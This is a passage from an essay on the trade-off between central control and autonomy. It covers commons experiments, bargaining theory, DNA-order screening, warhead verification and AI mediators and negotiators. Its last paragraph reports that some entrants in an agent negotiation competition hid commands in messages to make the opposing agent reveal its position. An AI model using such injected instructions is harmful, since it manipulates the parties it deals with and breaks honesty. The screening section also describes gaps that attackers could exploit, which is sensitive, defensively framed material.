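Both sides of the dispute over central control can cite this result. Five people made the decision with no ruler above them. But once they had voted, none of them could refuse the outcome, and the experimenter's computer enforced it perfectly at no cost. A binding vote among all the world's states would need somebody to enforce it. The experiment supports giving a group the power to bind all its members, but it doesn't show how to keep the enforcer under control.

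Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2013) used a mathematical model to ask whether enforcement should be local or global. In *A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons*, members of a large population repeatedly meet in small groups, and each group will probably suffer a disaster unless enough of its members contribute to preventing it. Some members also pay towards an institution that fines those who contribute nothing. People tend to copy whoever is doing well. Either one institution covers the whole population or each group has its own, and an institution works only if enough people pay for it.

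Local institutions produced much more cooperation than a global one, especially when people thought the risk of disaster was low. A global institution was at best slightly better than none. A few committed people can fund a local institution and show that it works, but a global one needs supporters across the whole population before it can fine anyone.

The model fits the history of the Baruch Plan, which needed nearly everyone's support before it could do anything. But the model's global institution depends on voluntary payments, unlike a government that can tax. Each disaster in the model also strikes only the group that failed to prevent it, so the other groups carry on and people copy the successful ones. A pandemic or a nuclear war, however, could spread from a group that failed to all those that had succeeded.

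### When one failure would be final

Long-lasting arrangements tend to have three features. People deal with each other repeatedly, so cheating today has a cost tomorrow. They can see what others do. And they can afford some losses while they find out which rules work. The features are not equally common among the dangers that worry writers on the distant future:

| Case | Repeated contact | Visible actions | Tolerable losses |
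|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel's pasture | Yes, over centuries | Yes | Yes, grass can grow back |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes, up to a point |
| Rival nuclear states | Yes | Partly; silos are easier to find than submarines | Crises, yes; a full-scale war, no |
| A small group with an engineered virus | Hardly any | Hardly at all | Perhaps not |

These differences help to explain why mutual restraint suits governments with nuclear arsenals better than small groups with a virus.

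Gradual penalties depend on the shared resource surviving the first offence. Suppose monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a farmer each season he overgrazes a pasture. If he does it for ten seasons, they will almost certainly catch him at least once, and the pasture will recover. If a single offence destroyed the pasture for ever, the same monitors would fail half the time, and no later fine could make up for the loss.

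Groups sometimes fail even when the danger is plain to everyone. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six students €40 each. Each group had to pay €120, half its total, into a joint account over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members risked losing all they had left. When that risk was 90 per cent, a student who paid a fair share in a group that reached the target kept €20, while one who paid nothing in a group that fell short kept €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups facing this risk reached the target. One in ten did when the risk was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

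Groups also cooperate less when they are unsure where disaster begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) found that groups usually paid enough to avoid a loss when they knew the exact amount needed. When they knew only that it lay within a range, they paid much less and nearly always fell short. Participants in both experiments could make non-binding proposals at most, so binding votes like those in Hauser's experiment might have helped.

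A world authority could make rules binding on everyone, including those who refused to sign up to them. But like anyone else, it could not learn from a failure that caused human extinction. Canada's fisheries officials discovered their error when the cod disappeared, a failure that people survived. A body responsible for preventing extinction would have to find its errors beforehand, from near misses, drills and outside critics, and it would need to leave those critics free to speak.

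## What economic theory says about the trade-off

Canada's officials had power over the whole Newfoundland cod fishery and set the quotas too high. In Bodrum, nobody had the power to limit the fishing boats. Economists can plot both kinds of failure on one graph and use it to ask when more central control does more good than harm.

### The institutional possibility frontier

In *The New Comparative Economics* (2003), Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues start from two dangers that every society faces. "Disorder" is the harm private people do to one another, through theft, fraud, accidents or monopoly prices. "Dictatorship" is the harm the state and its officials do, for example by seizing property or writing rules that protect a favoured firm from competitors. A state with enough power to prevent disorder also has enough power to do this kind of harm.

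Their graph shows losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis, in the same units. The institutional possibility frontier is the curve of arrangements from which a society can reduce disorder only by accepting more dictatorship. It resembles the safety-autonomy frontier, except that the axes measure losses, so a society wants to be as near as possible to the corner where both are zero. Some policies do worse than the frontier on both counts. Price controls, for instance, can lead to queues and bribery as well as political favouritism.

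Suppose investors need honest information from companies that sell shares. With the least state power, they rely on each company's wish to protect its reputation so that it can raise money again. With a little more, investors who feel cheated can sue. A regulator can go further by deciding what companies must disclose, inspecting their books and fining them. At the other extreme, the state takes over the sale of shares. The state can also combine these approaches, for example by writing the disclosure rules but leaving investors to enforce them in court. An investor then only has to prove that a company left out a required fact, which is harder for a bribed judge to ignore.

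The figures below are invented:

| Arrangement | Loss from disorder | Loss from dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Lawsuits | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Regulation | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| State ownership | 8 | 45 | 53 |

Moving from reputation to lawsuits adds 6 to the loss from dictatorship and takes 22 off the loss from disorder. Moving from lawsuits to regulation adds another 10 and removes 14. Moving from regulation to state ownership adds 27 and removes only 6, so regulation has the lowest total loss. On a smooth curve, the best point is where the slope is minus one. There, a small increase in the loss from dictatorship reduces the loss from disorder by the same amount, and moving further in either direction raises the total.

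That rule gives both losses the same weight. Someone who counted each unit of dictatorship double would choose lawsuits, which would total 44, compared with 50 for regulation. The horizontal axis measures only what officials take or destroy. Someone who also minds losing the power to refuse, even under officials who never abuse their position, would have to add that loss separately.

The position of the whole curve depends on what Djankov and colleagues call "civic capital", a society's ability to get its members to cooperate. They connect it with factors including education, ethnic divisions, inequality and the history of cooperation. If people in the example became more trustworthy and every loss from disorder halved, lawsuits would beat regulation, with total losses of 22 compared with 25.

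Technology can move the curve the other way. Before the American Civil War, the courts dealt with most commercial disputes. Then railways and other large firms grew powerful enough to overwhelm injured workers and customers in court, with better lawyers or bribes. Between 1887 and 1917, regulators took over much of the courts' work. Djankov and colleagues think this was a sensible response even if disorder was higher than in the mid-nineteenth century, because the old mixture of order and freedom was no longer available. Anyone who just compared the two periods might wrongly conclude that regulation had caused the disorder.

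Djankov and colleagues explain medieval law in the same way. In twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, local magnates could control local institutions, so royal judges made sense, although they gave the king more room to interfere. England was more peaceful and could rely on juries. These accounts are plausible, but nobody measured the curves, and it is easy to draw one that makes a known outcome look efficient. Djankov and colleagues also say that actual institutions may be far from the best point, either because a colonial power imposed them or because politicians keep them to stay in office.

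The smooth curve also depends on the assumption that the first steps towards control do the most good. The opposite might be true for the lone attackers in Bostrom's vulnerable world, if moderate policing caught hardly any of them and only near-total policing made people safe. The curve would then bulge away from the corner. The best arrangement never lies on such a bulge, so a society would have to choose between much less control and much more.

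### Pigou's two roads

How much freedom people give up for a given improvement depends on the method as well as the society. A traffic problem that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920 shows this. In its usual modern form, two roads join the same two towns. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and an hour with all of them. Since the short road is never slower, everybody takes it and spends an hour travelling.

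If half of the drivers took each road, those on the short road would need 30 minutes and the others 60, an average of 45. This is the lowest possible average, because if x is the share of drivers on the short road, the average in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest when x is one half. Drivers who choose their own road don't split evenly, because each ignores the delay they cause to others on the short road.

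An authority could order half of the drivers onto the long road. They would still spend an hour, and the others would save half an hour. Alternatively, it could charge a toll on the short road worth half an hour of a driver's time. Half of the drivers would then use the short road, because at that point the half-hour journey plus the toll would be equivalent to an hour on the long road. The average journey would take 45 minutes in both cases, but with the toll drivers would choose their own route.

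Someone must still set the toll, but a moderate mistake loses only a quarter of the gain. If the toll were worth 15 or 45 minutes instead of 30, the average journey would be about 49 minutes. A toll worth a full hour would empty the short road and lose the whole gain. With the 30-minute toll, drivers on the short road save 30 minutes but pay the equivalent of 30, so they are no better off unless they get some of the money back. If the authority shares the money equally among all the drivers, everyone ends up with the equivalent of a 45-minute journey.

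The economist Frank Knight replied to Pigou in 1924 that a private owner of the better road would charge the right toll out of self-interest. That is true in this example, because a toll worth half an hour also brings in the most money. But the owner would keep the whole gain, and someone who owned both roads could charge much more.

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden studied partial central control in *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004). In his model, an authority directs a share α of the traffic across any number of parallel routes, and everyone else then chooses selfishly. One simple strategy is to send the directed traffic to the routes that would be slowest under the best possible split, since few people would choose them. The average delay is then at most 1/α times the lowest possible, or at most 4/(3 + α) times if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. In that case,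 an authority that directs half of the traffic can keep the average delay within about 14 per cent of the lowest possible, compared with 33 per cent if it directs nobody.

A centre can thus do a lot of good without commanding everyone, provided the people it leaves alone respond predictably to delays and none of them can do much damage. Traffic meets both conditions, but a technology that lets one person kill millions fails the second, because that person may be among those the centre leaves alone.

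### The Coase theorem

Tolls need somebody with the power to impose them. Coase's alternative was for the people affected to pay one another, as the tannery village pays its neighbours. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011), Ellingsen and Paltseva give a modern statement of the theorem that economists later named after him. Voluntary bargaining is enough to reach an efficient outcome if three conditions hold:

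- Property rights are clear, and enforcement of them is perfect.
- All the parties have complete information.
- Negotiation costs nothing.

An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement remains, meaning no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In theory, bargaining should lead to an efficient outcome, because if an agreement missed a possible gain, somebody could propose a better one that gave everyone a share, and nobody would have a reason to turn it down.

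Ellingsen and Paltseva note that nobody has proved the Coase theorem in full generality, though economists usually take it to be true. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) calls it one of the most influential and controversial economic ideas since the Second World War, discusses the ambiguity surrounding it, and develops a version that is valid as economic logic.

The first condition matters because if the tannery village promises to pay and then refuses, its neighbours need a court, or some threat of their own, to make it pay. The theorem therefore assumes an authority that can enforce contracts. This is a much smaller job than running the lake, because the authority does not need to know what dumping is worth to anybody.

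Economists added the second condition only after learning how much trouble private information causes.

### Private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one of the simplest possible bargains, in which one person owns an object that another might buy. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only a range of possible values for the other. The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Either can walk away if they expect to lose, and no outsider puts in money.

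They proved that no bargaining procedure can always produce a sale when the buyer values the object more than the seller does and never produce one otherwise. The result covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and the AI delegates that some people now propose. They could rule out every procedure at once because they only had to examine those in which people tell the truth. If people would shade their offers in some procedure, a broker could ask for their true values and do the shading for them, with the same outcome.

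Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be one sixth, counting cases with no sale as zero. But the buyer can understate their value to pay less, and the seller can overstate theirs to be paid more. To make honesty worthwhile, a procedure has to leave each of them at least as well off as lying would. In this example, that requires an average gain of one sixth for each, or one third in total. Trade produces only half of that, so an outsider would have to supply the remaining sixth.

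Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure arranges a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If the seller values the object at 0.4 and the buyer values it at 0.6, in equilibrium the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and forgo a joint gain of 0.2.

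About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 per cent of the possible gain. For two parties with moderate stakes, that loss is tolerable in exchange for letting either of them refuse.

The theorem also has exceptions. If both sides know from the start that the buyer values the object more, they can fix a price in between. The theorem can also fail if only a few separate values are possible. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra pound is worth the same to a person however rich they are. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can be possible without this assumption, for instance if people dislike risk enough.

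Another exception, directly relevant to central control, arises when nobody has the right to refuse a deal. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown that people with private information can then reach efficient outcomes without a subsidy, though some of them will expect to do worse than if there had been no deal.

### Many parties

Larger groups face a much worse version of this problem. Suppose two neighbours could build a drain that costs 3. Each values it at either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only that neighbour knows which. They agree that if both claim the high value, each pays 1.5. If only one does, that person pays 2 and the other pays 1. If neither does, they don't build it.

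Under this rule, the two neighbours tell the truth and build the drain exactly when it is worth its cost. Someone who values the drain at 3 gains 1.25 on average by being honest. If they claimed the low value, they would pay less when the other neighbour claimed the high one but get no drain otherwise, for an average gain of 1. Someone who values it at 1 would lose money by claiming more.

Now suppose that 1,000 people could share a drain that costs 1,500. About half of them value it at 3 and the rest at 1, so it is worth about 2,000 in total. But in a group this large, one person's claim hardly affects whether the group builds the drain. So everyone who values it at 3 can claim to value it at 1, and pay at most 1. The group can then collect only about 1,000, unless it makes some people pay more than the drain is worth to them.

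Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that when everybody must agree to a proposal, the probability that a group agrees to one worth accepting falls towards zero as the group grows. They assume that people's private values are independent of one another and that some mild further conditions hold.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion for cases where neighbours' values are related but those of distant people hardly are. People who would gain from a change understate their gains, and those who would lose exaggerate their losses. Only the fear of blocking a change they want restrains them, and this fear fades as the group grows. In a large group, bargaining therefore either leaves things almost as they were or becomes coercive.

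They suggest American oil as an example. When several landowners drill into the same oil field, each has a reason to pump quickly before the others do. The landowners would get more from the field by running it as a single unit and sharing the proceeds. Almost everyone agreed about this, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery of oil, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully run as single units.

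Other economists, including Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, had shown that even a slight correlation between people's private information can solve the problem in theory. If neighbouring farms usually flood together, an organiser could offer each farmer a bet on the neighbour's report, designed so that only an honest farmer would want to take it. Lehrer and Neeman reply that in a large group the organiser would have to know what each person believes about every other. Their own result covers only rules that depend on the mixture of claims, regardless of who makes them. They think rules that treat people individually would be too complicated for a large group, but concede that some readers may disagree.

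### The freedom to stay out

Perfect information would not remove every obstacle to agreement. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked part of what "voluntary" means, which is that each person decides whether to take part before any bargaining begins. Only those who take part can reach an agreement.

Suppose six people each value a lighthouse at 1, and it costs 4. Everyone knows these figures. Those who join share the cost equally, but all six can see the light. The members build it only if at least five people join, since four would just break even.

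Anna is one of the six. If exactly four of the others join, her decision settles the matter. By joining, she gets the lighthouse for 0.8 and gains 0.2. If all five others join, they will build it without her, and joining costs her two thirds for nothing. In all other cases her choice makes no difference. If each of the others joins with probability p, she has no preference either way when

0.2 × 5p⁴(1 − p) = ⅔ × p⁵

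This simplifies to 1 − p = ⅔p, so p is 0.6. If everyone joins with that probability, nobody has a reason to change. The chance that at least five of the six join is only about 23 per cent, although the lighthouse is worth 2 more than it costs and nobody has lied.

Larger groups do worse here too. With twelve people and a cost of 8, at least nine must join for the members to gain overall. Each person then joins with a probability of about 0.28, and the chance that they build the lighthouse is roughly one in a thousand.

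Other outcomes are possible. If nobody expects the others to join, nobody joins. Five people might also join while the sixth enjoys the light for free. That would be efficient, but everyone would like to be the sixth. Dixit and Olson find that outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient one. They propose a kind of coercion to restore efficiency.

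When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game as an experiment, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts, especially in larger groups. This is a reason not to take the one-in-a-thousand figure literally.

Ellingsen and Paltseva consider two objections to the argument. A defender of Coase could say that the lighthouse example lacks the clear property rights the theorem requires, because nobody can stop outsiders from seeing a lighthouse. The defender could also ask why people would not reach the efficient outcome, since one exists. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer both objections with an example where the owner can exclude others and neither stable outcome is efficient.

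Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8. But suppose one family refuses to take part until the other has bought a cable, and the two then split the value of the late family's connection equally. The buyer would gain 4 from the good cable and 5 from the basic one, so it buys the basic one. The family that waited gains 10, more than the 8 from cooperating. Each family therefore has a reason to wait, but if both wait, neither gets electricity.

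The example depends on what a refusal involves. Few would deny that people may ignore offers for as long as they like. The example also assumes that somebody who stays out gives up the chance to make an offer, which is more debatable. Paltseva and Ellingsen use a different model of negotiation in a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*. They find that two parties always reach an efficient result, but that three or more who are free to stay away may still provide too little of a public good.

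They suggest changing who owns the shore. If each village owns its own stretch and may do what it likes there, the others have to persuade it to stop dumping. If the ten villages own the whole shore together, a village needs the others' permission before it can dump anything. Joint ownership takes away each village's right to act alone, but it doesn't put anybody above them, much as Törbel's villagers share their summer pasture.

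### Conditional commitments

People can also make promises that bind them only if enough others make the same promise. Suppose the six people can sign a contract to build the lighthouse that takes effect only if all six sign. If the others have all signed, Anna gains a third by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of them has not, her signature has no effect. So neither she nor anyone else ever does better by refusing.

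The contract makes every signature decisive, so nobody can leave the work to the others. It also protects early signers, who would otherwise risk paying for a project that too few people support. Treaties often include a milder condition of this kind. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls, had ratified it.

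The group has to agree on the threshold, which could cause another quarrel. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) show that people who care only about their own payoffs will vote for an efficient minimum number of members, and that the coalition will then form. But people who dislike inequality may insist on a larger coalition than is efficient, so that fewer outsiders free-ride, or may block an efficient one. Their experimental results were consistent with this.

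A rule that requires everyone's signature gives everyone a veto. If each of six people has a 5 per cent chance of refusing on principle, all six will sign about 74 per cent of the time. If each of 190 states has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, all of them will sign about 15 per cent of the time. Requiring only five of the six signatures would raise the chance of success to about 97 per cent if people refused only on principle, but it would also bring back the temptation to be the one who stays out.

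The promise also has to be believable. Suppose five people have signed and Anna refuses. Under the contract, the lighthouse will not be built, but the five could still gain 0.2 each by abandoning the contract and building it without her. If Anna expects them to do so, she will refuse. The contract works only if something prevents the five from making a new deal. This could be a court, a reputation for keeping their word, or a deadline after which it is too late to build.

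### Better information and the power to refuse

The three limiting results have different causes, so they call for different remedies:

| Result | Main assumptions | If everybody's values were known | If nobody could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson and Satterthwaite | Two parties with private values in overlapping ranges; no subsidy | They could make every worthwhile trade | They could make every worthwhile trade, but one side might expect to lose |
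| Mailath and Postlewaite | Many parties with independent private values; all must agree | The group could charge each person less than the project is worth to them | The group could go ahead, but some might pay more than they gain |
| Dixit and Olson | Costless bargaining among those who take part; anyone may stay out | No change | The group could provide the good |

In the example of the 1,000 people and the drain, anyone who knew how much each person valued the drain could charge 2.2 to those who value it at 3, and 0.8 to the rest. That would raise the 1,500 and leave everybody better off. Better information would stop people from lying about what they want, but those who could use the drain without paying would still have a reason to stay out.

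Someone who knows exactly what the drain is worth to each person could also charge them nearly that much, which is partly why people hide how much they value it.

Stronger property rights can discourage people from staying out if the group can exclude those who do not pay, for example by locking the drain or closing its markets to outsiders. But nobody can exclude one country from a stable climate. As the island families show, the power to exclude is also not always enough when insiders would rather sell access later than keep outsiders out.

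None of these results shows that a central authority would do better. The limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite found also apply to a government agency if people may turn down its offers. The agency's advantage is that it can overrule a refusal. Even then, it has to want an efficient result and design the right scheme.

The theory suggests that compulsion can be narrow. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, groups fail because some people stay away from the talks, so it might be enough to require everyone to attend while leaving them free to reject the terms. Private information could still prevent a deal, but nobody could gain by being absent.

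Large groups can also bargain through representatives. If the ten villages have 100 residents each, ten delegates are far more likely to agree on a drain than 1,000 villagers are. But each delegate must be able to commit the whole village, including residents who disagree. Each village can still refuse the deal, but if it accepts, a resident who voted against the drain has to help pay for it.

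## Whether new technology has eased the trade-off

Engineers have built tools for synthetic DNA, nuclear warheads and bargaining that are meant to work much like the imaginary dye that would spare the ten villages their barn searches. Whether such a tool eases the trade-off between safety and autonomy depends on what harm it prevents and what freedom or privacy it preserves. Who controls the tool also matters, because one body could still decide what counts as waste even if the searches ended.

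### Learning one fact and nothing else

A doorman who checks a driving licence only needs to know whether the customer is old enough, but he also sees their name and address. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) look for ways to avoid sharing such extra information. A system has "structured transparency" to the extent that it enforces chosen rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot gives everyone the total without revealing anybody's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing its contents.

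Three problems make this hard to achieve with paper and people. The first is that whoever receives information can copy it and use it for something else. The second is that facts come bundled together, and a fact separated from the rest is hard to verify. A customer could cut the date of birth out of their licence to hide the other details, but a doorman wouldn't trust it. People often get round both problems by letting a trusted third party see everything and report only the relevant fact, but this creates the third problem, which is that somebody has to watch the third party.

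Trask and colleagues' framework has five parts. For a tannery that must show how much it dumped without revealing its recipe, they would apply like this:

- **Input privacy:** whoever processes the tannery's records cannot read them.
- **Output privacy:** the neighbours cannot work out the recipe from the answer.
- **Input verification:** the neighbours can tell that the records are genuine.
- **Output verification:** they can tell that somebody ran the agreed calculation.
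- **Flow governance:** both sides have a guarantee that nobody will change the arrangement behind their backs.

Cryptography helps most with the first four parts. In theory, a computer can now calculate almost anything from data that its operator cannot read, though often slowly. The fifth part also needs institutions. Trask and colleagues deliberately do not address which facts people should be able to learn, and whoever decides that has a good deal of power. They also warn that privacy tools can reduce accountability, for example by making money laundering easier.

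### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Laboratories buy custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence of letters they want. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a genome of only about 30,000 letters, and a skilled person can build some viruses from bought DNA. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the American think tank IFP, explains that this makes the suppliers a useful place to stop a biological attack. But IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on this full-time.

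Checking orders raises two privacy problems. An order may contain a company's trade secrets, and a full list of dangerous sequences would help anyone looking for one. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, compares orders with the list while keeping both secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the steps:

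1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several "keyservers", which apply a secret key to the disguised piece without learning what it is.
3. The software removes the disguise. It now has a code for the piece that depends on the key, although it has never seen the key.
4. It sends the codes to a database of dangerous sequences encoded with the same key. The database looks for exact matches and replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed receipt to prove that the check took place.

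Ordinary arithmetic can show how the disguise works. Suppose the piece is the number 5, the supplier disguises it by cubing it, and the keyserver's secret key is to square what it receives. The supplier sends 125, the keyserver returns 15,625, and the supplier takes the cube root to get 25, which is 5 squared. The keyserver has done its part without receiving the 5. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so the real system uses calculations that are impractical to reverse.

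Each keyserver holds only a share of the key. In one arrangement, any three out of five can do the work together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The keyservers also limit how many pieces a supplier can encode, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by trying one sequence after another. A laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus can still receive the DNA by attaching a digital token from its biosafety officer.

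The developers tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA that real customers had ordered. It refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, all closely related to something on the list, so the developers counted no random false alarms. This is good evidence that screening need not get in the way of ordinary research, but weaker evidence about how many dangerous orders would get through, because hardly any real customers try to deceive the supplier.

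The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives suppliers a monthly test that includes 200 sequences they should flag. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the median supplier caught 96.75 per cent as of July 2026, missing six or seven. The suppliers know they are taking a test. When NIST placed twelve real orders containing fragments of viruses, suppliers filled three without asking any questions. Some may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so this is not necessarily a failure rate of one in four.

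An earlier test had much worse results. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them.

### Suppliers who do not take part

Baum and colleagues estimate that members of an industry consortium who screen voluntarily, using various systems, handle about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis by volume. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* puts the number of known suppliers at more than 700, of which only a small fraction have publicly identifiable screening.

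For illustration, suppose that suppliers who screen catch 97 per cent of dangerous orders. The table gives the chance of stopping an attacker:

| What the attacker does | If 80% of suppliers screen | If 95% screen |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from one supplier at random | 78% | 92% |
| Tries up to three at random, with no penalty for a refused order | 47% | 78% |
| Orders from a supplier known not to screen | 0% | 0% |

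Better software hardly helps in the last row, and neither does recruiting more suppliers unless every supplier joins. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at the funder Sentinel Bio set two targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies should screen their orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy would prevent the situation in the last row, but it would also make it harder for customers and the public to put pressure on careless firms.

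Suppliers who stay out also have a commercial advantage. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as the head of a company that pays for screening and sometimes turns away orders, which firms that skip the checks may then win. His company is like the seven villages that keep their agreement while three others dump, except that here a single firm that skips the checks could cause a catastrophe.

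This is why many suppliers want a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for compulsory screening in the United States, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, although any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is.

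The American government introduced a partial screening requirement on 5 November 2026, summarised in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* People who receive federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must normally block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and a laboratory that violates them can lose its funding for up to five years.

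Privately funded buyers are exempt, so a supplier who serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall also objects that the rules apply only in the United States and leave out the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. The Montreal Protocol similarly used access to trade as an incentive.

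The cryptography also leaves considerable power with whoever runs the system. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, point out that the SecureDNA Foundation generates the secret key, issues the certificates that all the others depend on, and releases the software. They also found that the servers could not verify which supplier was contacting them, so in some circumstances an intruder could have got round the limit on queries. A later version fixed this.

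Under the American policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and screening systems will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. An official who wanted to obstruct a harmless line of research could add its sequences to the list. Customers would notice that their orders were refused, but if the list is secret, they could not easily find out how far the interference went.

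### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

A country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince others that the warhead is real, but will not let them see how it works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without revealing its design, using an idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

The inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. Different parts of the warhead let different numbers through, so the raw counts would reveal its design. To prevent this, the host country secretly gives each detector a starting count that is the mirror image of what a genuine warhead would add. These numbers are invented:

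| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 300 | 800 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 200 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets through 450, 600 and 200 | 1,150 | 900 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. If every detector reads about 1,000, they know the object matches but learn nothing about its design. Real counts vary by chance, but the method makes this variation look the same for every detector too.

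The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead, which they might pick at random from a missile on active duty. They decide at random which set of detectors to use on which object. If the set prepared for the fake ends up on the reference warhead, the totals come out wrong. A cheating host would pass one round half the time, but would pass ten rounds only about once in a thousand attempts.

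The 2014 work was a computer simulation. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a version that could check whether two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes were identical without revealing how the cubes were arranged. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian used a different kind of radiation to distinguish test objects containing uranium from copies with lead in its place. These experiments used stand-ins, so they cannot give an error rate for real warheads, and no arms treaty yet relies on the method.

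If the method worked on real warheads, neither side would have to trust the other or hand its secrets to a central inspectorate. That would improve on the situation in 1946, when American consultants thought inspection was hopeless and wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants. But the method only checks objects that a country chooses to present, so it cannot find hidden warheads. It also gives governments no reason to disarm.

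### AI mediators and AI traders

Agreements between people with different interests usually fail for more ordinary reasons than nuclear secrecy. In 2024, Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could help people agree. Their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, asked small groups of British people for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. It drafted several statements for each group and predicted how each member would rank them. It then used a voting rule to choose one, asked the members to criticise it, and revised it.

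More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so a professional might have done better. People also give up nothing by signing a statement, whereas a village that accepts a deal over the lake has to live with dirtier water.

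Later experiments let AI agents make deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, reported in 2026, 69 employees each had $100 to spend. An AI agent asked each of them what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled with the other agents without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Strangers might be less forgiving than colleagues, and the average deal was worth only about $22, but the experiment suggests that agents can arrange exchanges too small for people to bother with.

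In a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Agents that behaved warmly did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used tricks that would not work on a person, such as hiding commands in messages to make the other agent reveal its position.

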